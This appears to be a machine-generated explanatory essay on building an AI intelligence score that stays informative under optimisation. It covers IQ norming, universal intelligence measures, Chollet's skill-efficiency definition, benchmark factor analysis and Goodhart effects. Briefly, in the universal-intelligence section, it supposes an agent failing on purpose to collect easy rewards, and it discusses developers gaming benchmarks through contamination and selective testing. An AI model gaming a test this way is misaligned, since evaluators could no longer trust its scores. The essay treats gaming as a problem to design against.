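# Designing an intelligence test for AI systems that stays informative when developers optimise for it

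## What an intelligence quotient for machines would be

A machine intelligence quotient is a single score meant to rank AI systems by general intelligence, much as an IQ score ranks people. The term has no agreed definition. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, found that researchers used it loosely and in several senses, mostly in work on fuzzy systems (software that reasons with degrees of truth). He also thought the name was a mistake, because an intelligence quotient compares an individual with a population of its own species at the same stage of development, and AI systems have no species and no obvious group to be compared with.

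### How human IQ works

Early psychologists really did compute a quotient. They divided a child's mental age, as estimated by a test, by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so that a twelve-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old had an IQ of 83. Modern tests keep the name and drop the division. The publisher first gives the test to a large group of people, the norm sample, and then reports every later result as a position within that sample:

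IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m) / s

Here x is the person's raw score, m is the average raw score of people of that age in the norm sample, and s is the standard deviation of those scores, a measure of their spread. Publishers also adjust the raw scores to follow a bell curve. The average person therefore scores 100, about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score above 130. An IQ of 115 is a rank among people of the same age, not a count of anything the person can do, so someone who scores 120 is not 20 percent more intelligent than someone who scores 100.

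The rank is only as good as the sample used to calculate it. The current Wechsler test for adults, the WAIS-5, has a norm sample of 2,020 people, according to Pearson's *WAIS-5 by the numbers* (2025). Pearson collected the norms in 2023 and 2024, for ages 16 to 90, and matched the sample to the census on five demographic variables. These people all belong to one population, in which those who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Because of this pattern, which psychologists summarise as a general factor, g, a few minutes of number puzzles can be evidence about a person's reasoning on other tasks.

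The sample also has to stay representative for some years. Publishers re-norm their tests every 10 to 15 years because people have tended to do better on old tests than earlier generations did, a drift known as the Flynn effect. The traditional estimate is three IQ points a decade. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* describes the corresponding correction used in diagnosing intellectual disability, which subtracts 0.3 points for each year the norms are out of date. The same paper found a smaller drift on the newest Wechsler test. Even with a century of human data, researchers still disagree about whether intelligence rose along with the scores. The gains differ between abilities, and *To g or Not to g?* recounts that some researchers call the effect "hollow", meaning that people got better at certain subtests without becoming more intelligent.

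Finally, the test takers must not have trained on the items, because even brief preparation can raise scores. *How to Get Better* reviews experiments in which students watched a short video explaining the rules behind figural matrices, which are grids of shapes with one missing. These students scored higher on a matrices test than students who had watched an unrelated video, such as one about nutrition. Gains of this kind usually reflect skill at the particular test. Retaking a test also helps. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* cites an analysis which found that scores on many ability tests rise until about the third sitting and then level off.

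### Why AI systems do not fit the method

None of these conditions holds for AI. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, called the idea of an average machine "ridiculous", because no normative population of machines exists. There are few leading systems at any moment, and many of them are related. A developer often releases one model in several sizes, and other groups retrain openly released models and give them new names. Related models share training data and so tend to make the same mistakes. Twenty models in a norm group may therefore provide much less information than twenty unrelated people would.

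A machine IQ would shift whenever the norm group changed. Suppose the norm group is twenty systems that average 60 correct answers out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. A system with 60 correct answers then has an IQ of 100. If a developer adds ten small models that each get 40 right, the average drops to about 53, the standard deviation grows to about 12.5, and the same system's IQ rises to 108. A few months later, a new generation replaces the whole group and averages 70, with a standard deviation of 10. The same system now has an IQ of 85. The designer could freeze the norm group, but new systems would soon score far above every system in it, and their rank within the group would then give little information about their ability.

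Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue against using human norms because correlations found among people need not hold among machines. Completing a number series is a good indicator of g in humans, yet simple software can do it. Reading distorted letters is probably a poor indicator of a person's intelligence, yet websites used that task for years to keep software out. One can even write a program that fails a test's easy items and solves its hard ones, so an item's difficulty for people does not determine its difficulty for machines.

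*AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) points out that psychologists keep their tests from the people who will take them, whereas AI researchers have commonly used public problem collections. A developer can prepare a system by training it on anything published, including the test itself, and can do so far more often than a student could.

### A small program with an average IQ

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) was an early demonstration that human intelligence tests do not carry over to machines. The program had about 960 lines of code and searched each question for keywords. If it found "number" and "sequence", for instance, it checked whether the numbers formed an arithmetic progression, a geometric progression, a Fibonacci series or another common pattern, and continued the pattern. For puzzles that ask for letters that finish one word and begin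 the next, it tried entries from a word list. That covered two of the nine common question types Sanghi and Dowe had identified. When the program could not handle a question, such as one with pictures, they gave it the expected score from guessing, which is 1/n of a mark for a question with n options.

The program averaged 96.27 on twelve IQ tests. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on nine of them, eight of which were by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but only 59, 60 and 84 on the other three. The authors attributed the difference to the tests' content, saying the program did well on mathematics and pattern recognition and badly on general knowledge and language.

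The result should be discounted somewhat, because most of the questions were reformatted by hand before being entered, and a small change in wording could make the program fail. Several of the tests also came from websites and had little in common with a supervised clinical test. But these weaknesses also strengthen the argument, since such a brittle program still scored close to the human average. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later described the program as a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work.

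*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out that IQ tests assume the test taker is not simply a collection of specialised algorithms built to answer common IQ questions. This is so safe to assume of humans that nobody needs to state it, because a person who continues number series well has learned to do so with a mind that does many other things. The assumption failed for the Perl program, which could do almost nothing else. Hernández-Orallo suggests that in such cases we are really evaluating the researchers, just as the team behind the chess computer Deep Blue could be said to have defeated Kasparov.

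Better test questions did not solve the problem. Hernández-Orallo had earlier helped design the C-test, whose sequence puzzles have a mathematically defined difficulty, roughly the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. The Perl program scored slightly better than humans on that test as well. Keeping only the questions that defeat current machines does not help either. In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that intelligence researchers compile a special battery of tests for computers, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that the researchers would have to revise it year after year as the technology advanced. Each version would distinguish humans from the machines of the day, but it would not measure intelligence.

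The 2003 result shows that a high IQ score alone is not enough to distinguish broad ability from narrow preparation. Training can do automatically what Sanghi and Dowe did by hand. If the training data contain enough matrix puzzles, a language model may learn routines for solving them. This does not make the scores of present-day models meaningless, since these models are not collections of hand-written rules and can do much more than IQ puzzles.

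### The vocabulary of AI testing

Capability means what a system can do across tasks, including tasks not on the test. Developers mostly estimate it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 school mathematics problems with an answer key. The construct is the quality the designer wants to measure, which in this example is mathematical reasoning. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. If high-scoring systems also solve new problems written by a teacher, that is evidence of validity.

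Contamination is the presence of test tasks, or close copies of them, in a system's training data, as happens when a developer's web crawl picks up a forum page with the 500 problems and their answers. The usual protection is a held-out set of, say, 200 further problems that the examiner keeps from developers and uses only for scoring. The harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and may use. The same model may get quite different results with a calculator and three attempts than with one attempt and no calculator. Saturation occurs when the best systems score so near the ceiling that the test can no longer distinguish between them, as when five systems all get between 97 and 99 percent.

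*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release and that researchers have documented contamination across widely used ones. It recommends funding a continuing supply of new tests, with held-out sets under strict access controls, instead of looking for a definitive benchmark.

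### Goodhart's law

Contamination and narrow preparation are examples of a problem that economists noticed long before language models. In the early 1970s central banks began setting money supply targets to control inflation. Each chose the measure of money that had the steadiest past relationship with incomes, and hence with prices. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

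In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a banking blog, Goodhart calls the law a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. He grants that the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 would have weakened some of the relationships anyway. Still, the law had a plausible mechanism, because financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset, which makes a target for one kind of money less effective (McIntyre, 2000).

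The most quoted version comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but his is more useful to a test designer. It describes how a statistical relationship, here the one between score and capability, tends to break down under pressure, so a designer can ask how much pressure a given test can take before that happens. Strathern's wording, read literally, leaves no room for that question because it implies that any measure fails once it becomes a target.

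A Goodhart effect occurs when people or systems optimise for a measure and thereby weaken its link to what it stands for. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways this can happen. Gaming, a narrower term, means raising or lowering a score without changing the capability, for example by memorising the 500 answers. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, write that developers usually optimise for an AI benchmark as it gains influence, and that the benchmark may eventually measure familiarity with its own structure. Goodhart also warns about the examiner, since an authority that has set a target often wants to show success and may not intervene when it sees someone manipulating the outcome.

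### Three uses of a score

How much this matters depends on how people use the score. The simplest use is to describe a system. A hospital that wants to know whether a model can summarise patient records needs a test with relevant tasks and realistic conditions. A single number is often the wrong form for such a description. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin prefer a profile, which could show, for example, that one model is more accurate than another but its confidence is less reliable.

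A buyer comparing two systems needs scores obtained under the same conditions and a difference too large to be due to chance. Errors that shift every score equally don't affect the ranking. If contamination adds five points to every score, the ranking is still right, even though each score misdescribes its system. The ranking can be wrong if contamination adds ten points to one system's score and none to another's.

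Steering development is the most demanding use of a test score. A developer consults the score to decide which training data to buy, which method to keep and which version to release, so each decision favours whatever raises the score. A test might rank all existing systems correctly and still fail at this, because its scores tracked capability among systems that nobody had built for the test. A developer who builds new systems to score well will find the easiest way to do so, which may be to drill them on similar questions. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that school achievement tests can be good indicators under normal teaching, but lose this value when the scores become the goal of the teaching.

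Even if a designer declares that a test is only for ranking, developers have a reason to optimise for it once customers and investors compare systems by the score. Optimising for a test is not always harmful. A learner who practises for a driving test on unfamiliar roads, in ordinary traffic, mostly becomes a better driver, because there is hardly an easier way to pass. Can someone build a test for AI systems with the same property, so that optimising for it also raises the capability it measures?

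## Choosing what the score should measure

A driving test can serve as a target for learners because examiners broadly agree on what good driving is. Researchers have no such agreement about general intelligence, so the designer of a machine intelligence quotient has to decide what it should measure before writing any tasks. The four serious candidates are success across all computable environments, efficiency in learning new skills, a human-like set of abilities, and a statistical factor that benchmark scores share. The choice affects which system scores highest and which shortcuts developers can use to raise their scores.

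### Success across all computable environments

The most general proposal comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they describe every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar when it is right. Chess or a written exam can take the same form. The agent's score is then

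Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program can generate. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest such program, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The weights cannot all be equal, because infinitely many equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think an intelligent agent should follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

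Suppose only three environments existed. In the first, the agent earns rewards by alternating between two buttons. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then get a larger one for sliding down. The third is chess. The program lengths below are invented, and real ones would be much longer.

| Environment | K (bits) | Weight | General learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
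|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating buttons | 3 | 0.125 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Slide | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 | 0.00098 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.12** | **0.00098** |

The learner cannot play chess, yet it scores more than 120 times as much as the chess program. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below an agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Their top-ranked agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

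Nobody can compute K in general or run an agent in infinitely many environments, so the formula is a definition that can't be used directly as a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test from it by sampling. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight instructions, plus one they added for random numbers, and ran each program as an environment. When a program's bits are random, each additional bit halves the chance of drawing it. Shorter programs are therefore drawn more often, which supplies the weights, so the score is just the average reward. They also ran each program a second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

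Most agents were tested on 10,000 samples. In runs of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as expected, from one that only tracked the average reward of each action up to an approximation of AIXI. In shorter runs, the AIXI approximation lost its lead because it learned slowly. Even a test of "universal" intelligence must therefore specify how long the agent may practise.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) estimated in *Measuring universal intelligence* that the 16 or so simplest environments carry about 95 percent of the weight in Legg and Hutter's sum, so nearly all of the score comes from trivial patterns. They designed a test that adapts to the agent and that the examiner can stop at any time. It starts with the simplest environments and allows a microsecond in each. The time then increases until it suits the agent's speed, and the complexity rises after positive rewards and falls after negative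 ones. The test uses only environments where random play yields zero reward on average and the agent can always still influence its rewards.

They also guarded against cheating. An agent could fail slightly on purpose to return to easy environments and collect full marks there, so they made the drop in complexity proportional to the negative reward, which counts towards the score. An agent could also make a few lucky moves and then stop, so their averaging rule counts fewer moves the longer the agent waits. If it makes ten moves in the first ten seconds and then does nothing until the hundredth second, only its first move counts. No environment appears twice, so an agent can't benefit from memorising one during the test.

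In a discussion of the forum post *AIXI-style IQ tests*, a commenter pointed out that the test leaves out environments where a mistake can cut the agent off from all influence on its future rewards. A system built to maximise the score would therefore never learn to watch for fatal errors. The reply in the thread was that an agent needs many attempts to learn from such environments, which a reasonably quick test has no room for. This is a fair reason to leave them out of a test used only for measurement, but a weaker one when developers optimise for the score.

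### The reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, or in the theory's terms, the reference machine that runs it. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, so the choice of language hardly matters when measuring complexity. But it can change a score a great deal, because ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

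Hibbard (2009) proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that the choice of machine can give any one environment a weight of 0.5 and make the combined weight of all the others as small as one likes. The proof uses a machine on which the one-bit program "1" generates the chosen environment and every other working program has to start with a long row of zeros. In the toy case, if the chosen environment is chess and the row has ten zeros, the chess program scores 0.5 and the general learner's score falls from 0.12 to about 0.0001.

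*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that any computable policy, including "do nothing", scores almost the maximum on some machine. That machine gives a large weight to an environment where reward stops permanently once the agent departs from the policy. AIXI can score close to the minimum if the test uses a different machine from the one AIXI was built on.

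Legg and Hutter acknowledged from the start that rankings could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be small among highly capable agents if the machine was simple. Legg and Veness provide some support for this, since their results stayed qualitatively the same when they changed the number of symbols in BF from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, or swapped the order of reward and observation. But these are all variants of a single language, and Legg and Veness describe their evidence as one data point. Nobody has found a natural machine that would settle which one to use. Leike and Hutter point out that requiring a machine to have a short translation into some standard machine only shifts the choice to which machine is the standard.

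Weighting environments equally doesn't help either. Hibbard considers finite environments that never return to an earlier state and gives the same weight to all those of the same size. Every agent then gets the same score, because across the whole collection, past observations don't help predict future ones. A useful score therefore has to give some kinds of environment more weight than others. Hibbard suggests using an ordinary numerical programming language as the reference machine, because people describe the physical world largely in numbers.

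Developers can also use the weights to decide what to improve. Legg and Veness note that if the reference machine made lists easy to describe, a developer could raise an agent's score fastest by improving how it handles list-like environments. Leike and Hutter describe a cruder method, storing in a table whatever AIXI would do for the first k steps. If each step counts 5 percent less than the one before, the first 90 steps carry 99 percent of the weight. Nobody will build the table, because it would have to cover every possible history of those steps, but the proof shows that even this very general measure does not exclude memorisation in principle.

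Most real benchmarks consist of existing tasks rather than random programs, but they also have a weighting problem. A benchmark with five sets of arithmetic problems and one of planning problems is mostly an arithmetic test. Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, try to correct for this by measuring how complex the tasks are and how much they differ. They estimate a task's complexity by training many randomly chosen neural networks on it and recording the smallest network that reaches each level of performance. To compare two tasks, they train a network on mixtures of both and measure how far its performance departs from a straight line between its results on each task alone. They then plot each task as a point whose distance from the origin represents its complexity and whose direction depends on its dissimilarity to the other tasks. They move each point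 towards the origin according to the agent's performance, and the score is the volume of the shape that the points enclose.

The simplest case has two unrelated tasks of complexity 10, so the shape is a right-angled triangle. An agent that achieves 90 percent on one task and 10 percent on the other scores ½ × 9 × 1 = 4.5. An agent that achieves 50 percent on both scores ½ × 5 × 5 = 12.5, although both agents average 50 percent. A copy of either task would add no area, so a developer gets no extra credit when the test measures the same skill twice.

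The method is still some way from practical use. Pereyda and Holder tried it on four image-classification sets and two pole-balancing games, which turned out to cover only about two dimensions of ability. For single-layer networks, the score fell once the networks passed a certain size, although average performance did not. The distances also depend on the networks used to measure them, so the method still has a version of the reference machine problem. Pereyda and Holder leave modern large models to future work.

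### Efficiency in learning new skills

A system can do well on many tasks because it learns quickly or because its developer prepared it for those tasks. To separate the two, François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks went beyond that experience. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, he argued, a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task. That skill alone is therefore weak evidence of how the system would handle something new.

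Leaving out some refinements, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × G / (P + E) ]

w is the value of reaching a given level of skill at the task. G is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the training examples do not already supply. P stands for priors, the share of the solution the system had before learning, and E for the relevant information it took in during learning. Suppose two systems reach the same level in an unfamiliar card game, with w = 1 and G = 0.6. One started with little useful knowledge (P = 0.1) and learned from a moderate number of games (E = 0.2), so it scores 2. The other needed fewer games (E = 0.1), but its developer had built in half of the solution (P = 0.5), so it scores 1.

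Nobody can calculate G, P and E for a large language model, because all three depend on the shortest program that solves a task, which, like Legg and Hutter's K, is uncomputable. Even a developer cannot say how much of the solution to a puzzle was in the trillions of words its model trained on. Examiners therefore usually control P and E instead of measuring them. They give every system the same few examples of a new task, and write tasks that require only knowledge nearly everyone has. Chollet suggested a short list of such knowledge based on what infants understand early, such as objects, goals, counting and simple geometry, and built the ARC-AGI puzzles on it.

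Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet more fundamentally, because they do not count efficiency as part of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just for having a smaller brain. This is an objection to measures that penalise brain size or computing power, but Chollet penalises knowledge and experience. Legg and Hutter also accept that their own measure reflects how quickly an agent learns from data, since rewards missed while learning lower the total. So the dispute is mainly about whether knowledge that a system brings to the test should count against it.

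If developers will optimise for a test, its score should account for preparation (P), because they can easily add more of it. A developer can game the score by generating a million practice puzzles in the style of the test and training the system on them. The system then has a high P while the examiner assumes a low one, so the score overstates how well the system learns. But a developer who cannot predict the tasks can do little except make the system better at learning, so of the four constructs this one comes closest to the driving test.

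### A battery of human abilities

A designer can start from human intelligence, the one kind of general intelligence that psychologists have studied at length, instead of searching for a definition that fits any possible agent. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 percent, and a system that scores 100 percent counts as AGI.

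Reynolds (2025) immediately objected to the equal weights in *From Checklists to Clusters*, arguing that abilities differ in how much others depend on them. For example, a system can still learn and reason if it is slow, but it cannot build on its experience if it retains nothing. He suggests illustrative weights based on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in humans and on which abilities seem to support the rest.

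| Ability | GPT-4 (of 10) | GPT-5 (of 10) | Weight in Reynolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13% |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 | 14% |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 8% |
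| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 8% |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6% |
| **Total with equal weights** | **27** | **57** | |

With Reynolds's weights, GPT-4, a model from 2023, would get 30 percent instead of 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, would get 64 instead of 57. He considers a system without lasting memory to be missing something essential, yet under his weights a zero for memory storage lowers the overall score less than before. Any weighted average lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another, so if an ability is necessary, the designer needs a minimum requirement for it or a rule that multiplies, like Pereyda and Holder's volume.

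With equal weights, a developer can also see which points are easiest to gain. Raising GPT-5's speed score from 3 to 10 would add seven points, as many as all of its reasoning on new problems contributes. Reynolds describes subtler workarounds: a model can appear to remember a user's preferences because the whole conversation is still in its input, or appear to recall facts accurately because it is searching a database. He proposes testing again after a delay and without such aids. If a model scored 70 percent on reasoning one day and 30 percent on similar problems the next, he would not credit it with 70 percent.

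Hendrycks and colleagues partly address gaming by defining their battery as a specification of tasks rather than a fixed dataset, so testers can write new questions or use the best evaluations available at the time. However, two testers may choose different questions and get different totals, which makes scores harder to compare. The scale also ends at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so scores for those two abilities could no longer distinguish it from a stronger successor.

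A test battery designed for people also relies on assumptions about people, such as correlations between abilities, that may not hold for machines. The best defence of Hendrycks and colleagues is that they measure the ten abilities separately instead of inferring nine of them from one. But they still judge each ability from a sample of tasks. A person who can recall one story after a delay can usually recall others, but testers need to check whether the same is true of an AI system.

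### A general factor in benchmark scores

The remaining approach derives the weights from the data. A researcher collects the scores of many models on many benchmarks and calculates how the benchmarks correlate. If models that do well on one tend to do well on the rest, factor analysis can summarise the pattern with a single number per model, as psychologists do when they extract g from human test scores. The share of variance explained shows how much of the difference between models that number captures.

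A single factor accounts for much of the variation in language models' test scores. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found a general factor that accounted for 85 percent of the variance. The figure for human test batteries is usually below 50 percent. Ilić and Gilles Gignac later examined 591 models on 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), and again found a general factor, along with a narrower one for knowledge and reading. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues attributed nearly 80 percent of the variation among openly released base models to a single component.

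Other analyses find more structure. Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) and needed three factors to explain the results, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI published *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which found a second component after the general one. This component set apart Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively strong on agentic tasks and relatively weak in vision and mathematics. Because it tracks one developer's models, it probably reflects that developer's training choices more than any natural division of intelligence.

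The general component could also have a mundane origin, because larger models trained on more data do better at almost everything. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between model size and his factor. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a part that depends on scale, with a variance of 4, and a part specific to that benchmark, with a variance of 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 4/5 = 0.8. With ten such benchmarks, the first principal component explains (1 + 9 × 0.8)/10 = 82 percent of the variance, close to what researchers have reported. Yet among models of the same scale, the correlation would be zero. Vocabulary and running speed would likewise correlate among children aged four to fourteen, because older children are better at both.

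Shared training has a similar effect. Many models on public leaderboards are related, so Ilić's 1,232 entries amount to far fewer independent cases. Developers also produce correlation if they all train on similar web text and prepare for the same well-known benchmarks.

A defender can reply that human g may have shared causes too, such as health and schooling, and is still useful for prediction. Likewise, a factor that mostly reflects scale can rank existing models quite well, and measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, benefit from this. But the factor becomes misleading when a developer optimises for it. The correlations come from models whose scores rose together, mostly because the models grew. A developer who drills a model on the three benchmarks with the largest weights raises its factor score without making it bigger or better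 at anything else. Correlations across finished models can't show whether the factor stands for something that training can improve. To find out, researchers would have to raise one ability deliberately and see whether the others follow.

### The objection from uneven ability

All four constructs produce a single number, which some philosophers think is a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability with surprising failures, sometimes within the same area. They accept that general intelligence exists, as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. But they argue that there are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort and weight them. For any carefully built model that scores a system's intelligence, there will always be another, about equally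 plausible, that gives a very different score.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that human abilities are not a neutral standard either. People learn language easily, but they are poor at abstract logic, have tiny working memories and cannot sense electric fields in water. A test based on human strengths treats one species' profile as if it were intelligence itself. They also conclude that neither an absurd error nor a high IQ score is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

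Their argument is convincing against any claim that 3.56 is the true value, but it is weaker against rankings, because many rankings do not depend on the exact weights. In the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 on seven abilities and level on the other three, so any set of positive weights puts GPT-5 first. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves concede a similar ranking, that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric.

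The weights do matter when each system is stronger in a different area. Suppose one system scores 9 for mathematics and 5 for vision, and another scores 6 and 7. The first leads by 7 to 6.5 when the two areas count equally, but falls behind once vision has more than 60 percent of the weight. Leading systems from competing developers are likely to differ in this way, and buyers and investors care most about comparing those systems. A designer can publish each system's separate scores, calculate the overall score under a range of defensible weights, and declare a system the winner only if it leads under nearly all of them. Reynolds similarly recommends reporting the equal-weight score beside the reweighted one, with a range for each uncertain choice.

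For a score that developers will optimise for, I would therefore combine two of the constructs. Each task should require learning something unfamiliar from limited experience, as Chollet proposes, and the tasks together should cover a list of abilities like that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

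## How optimisation separates score from capability

The score from a test built on that plan would still differ somewhat from the ability it estimates. How optimisation affects this difference depends on what causes it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four kinds of Goodhart effect: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### The four kinds

Regressional effects come from chance. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score. That version is probably better than most of the others, but it probably also got lucky with the questions, so its score overstates its ability. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure avoids this, because anyone who selects on an inexact score also selects for its errors.

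Extremal effects appear when score and ability rise together in the usual range but not outside it, as with a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was designed for. Something similar happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems on which top systems reached nearly 80 percent. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, recount that OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Moving from 30 to 60 percent presumably took better programming, whereas many of the last points depended on guessing which correct solution a faulty test would accept.

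Both of these effects can arise when a developer only chooses among existing systems, whereas causal effects arise when the developer changes a system. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the example of answer length. Good answers may tend to be long because informative answers take more words, so a grader that favours length will often be right. But if a developer just trains a model to write more, the score rises without the answers becoming more informative. Language models used as graders do favour longer answers, according to Landgrebe and Smith. Contamination can work the same way, since a leaked answer raises the score without changing anything else.

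Adversarial effects require two parties with different goals, in this case an examiner who wants to know which system is better and a developer who wants to rank first. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, some developers privately tested many variants and published only the best. This is deliberate regressional selection. An adversary generally works through the other three kinds of effect, but seeks out large errors instead of leaving their size to chance.

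### The regressional case in numbers

Let the score s be the sum of ability a and an independent error. Suppose ability follows a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, and the error follows one with mean 0. For a system that scored s, the probability of a particular ability a depends on how common that ability is and how common the required error, s − a, is. Multiplying the two bell curves gives a third, which peaks where

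(a − 100)² / Var(ability) + (s − a)² / Var(error)

is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero and solving for a gives

expected ability = 100 + (s − 100) × Var(ability) / [Var(ability) + Var(error)]

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from ability. If ability has a standard deviation of 15 and the error has a standard deviation of 7.5, the share is 225 / (225 + 56.25) = 0.8. A system that scores 145 then has an expected ability of 100 + 45 × 0.8 = 136, so on average 9 of the 45 points above the mean are luck.

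Now suppose developers tune their systems to the test, some much more than others, and the error deviation rises to 15. The share falls to 0.5, and the same score of 145 implies an ability of only about 122. Scores that high also become more common, with about one system in 59 reaching 145, compared with about one in 270 before the tuning.

As with contamination, uneven gains can distort the ranking. With the numbers above, a system from a group that did not tune has an expected ability of 132 if it scores 140, while a tuned system that scores 145 has an expected ability of only 122.

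*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional kind the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it, as in the formula above. However, the examiner needs to know the error variance to apply this correction, and tuning changes that variance. Still, as long as the variance is the same for everyone, a higher score always means higher expected ability. Errors of this kind make optimisation less productive but can't make it harmful.

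### Why the tail of the error matters

Errors that follow a bell curve are almost never very large. Suppose instead that most test-specific tricks add a few points and a very few add fifty or more. Specifically, the chance of an error above x points is (5/x)³ for any x above 5. This error has a standard deviation of 4.3 points, less than in the first example. The table compares the chance that ability alone puts a system far above 100 with the chance that the error alone does.

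| Points above 100 | Through ability alone | Through error alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 216 |
| 60 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1,728 |
| 90 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 5,832 |

A system that scores 130 is more likely to be capable than lucky, but one that scores 190 is probably a fairly ordinary system whose score contains a huge error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. It models optimisation as keeping only systems that score above a cut-off t and then raising t. Its first result assumes that ability has a finite mean and no upper limit, and that the error is independent of ability and has a thin tail. A thin tail means that, as t rises, the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t. Under these assumptions, the expected ability of the systems above the cut-off grows without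 limit as t rises.

The other result also assumes independence and a finite mean, but a heavy-tailed error. When two such errors have a very large sum, one of them nearly always accounts for most of it. The tail of the error must also be sufficiently heavier than the tail of ability: for some power p above 1, t^p × P(ability > t) / P(error > t) must shrink to zero as t grows. As the cut-off rises, the expected ability of the selected systems then approaches the population average, so they are on average no better than systems picked at random.

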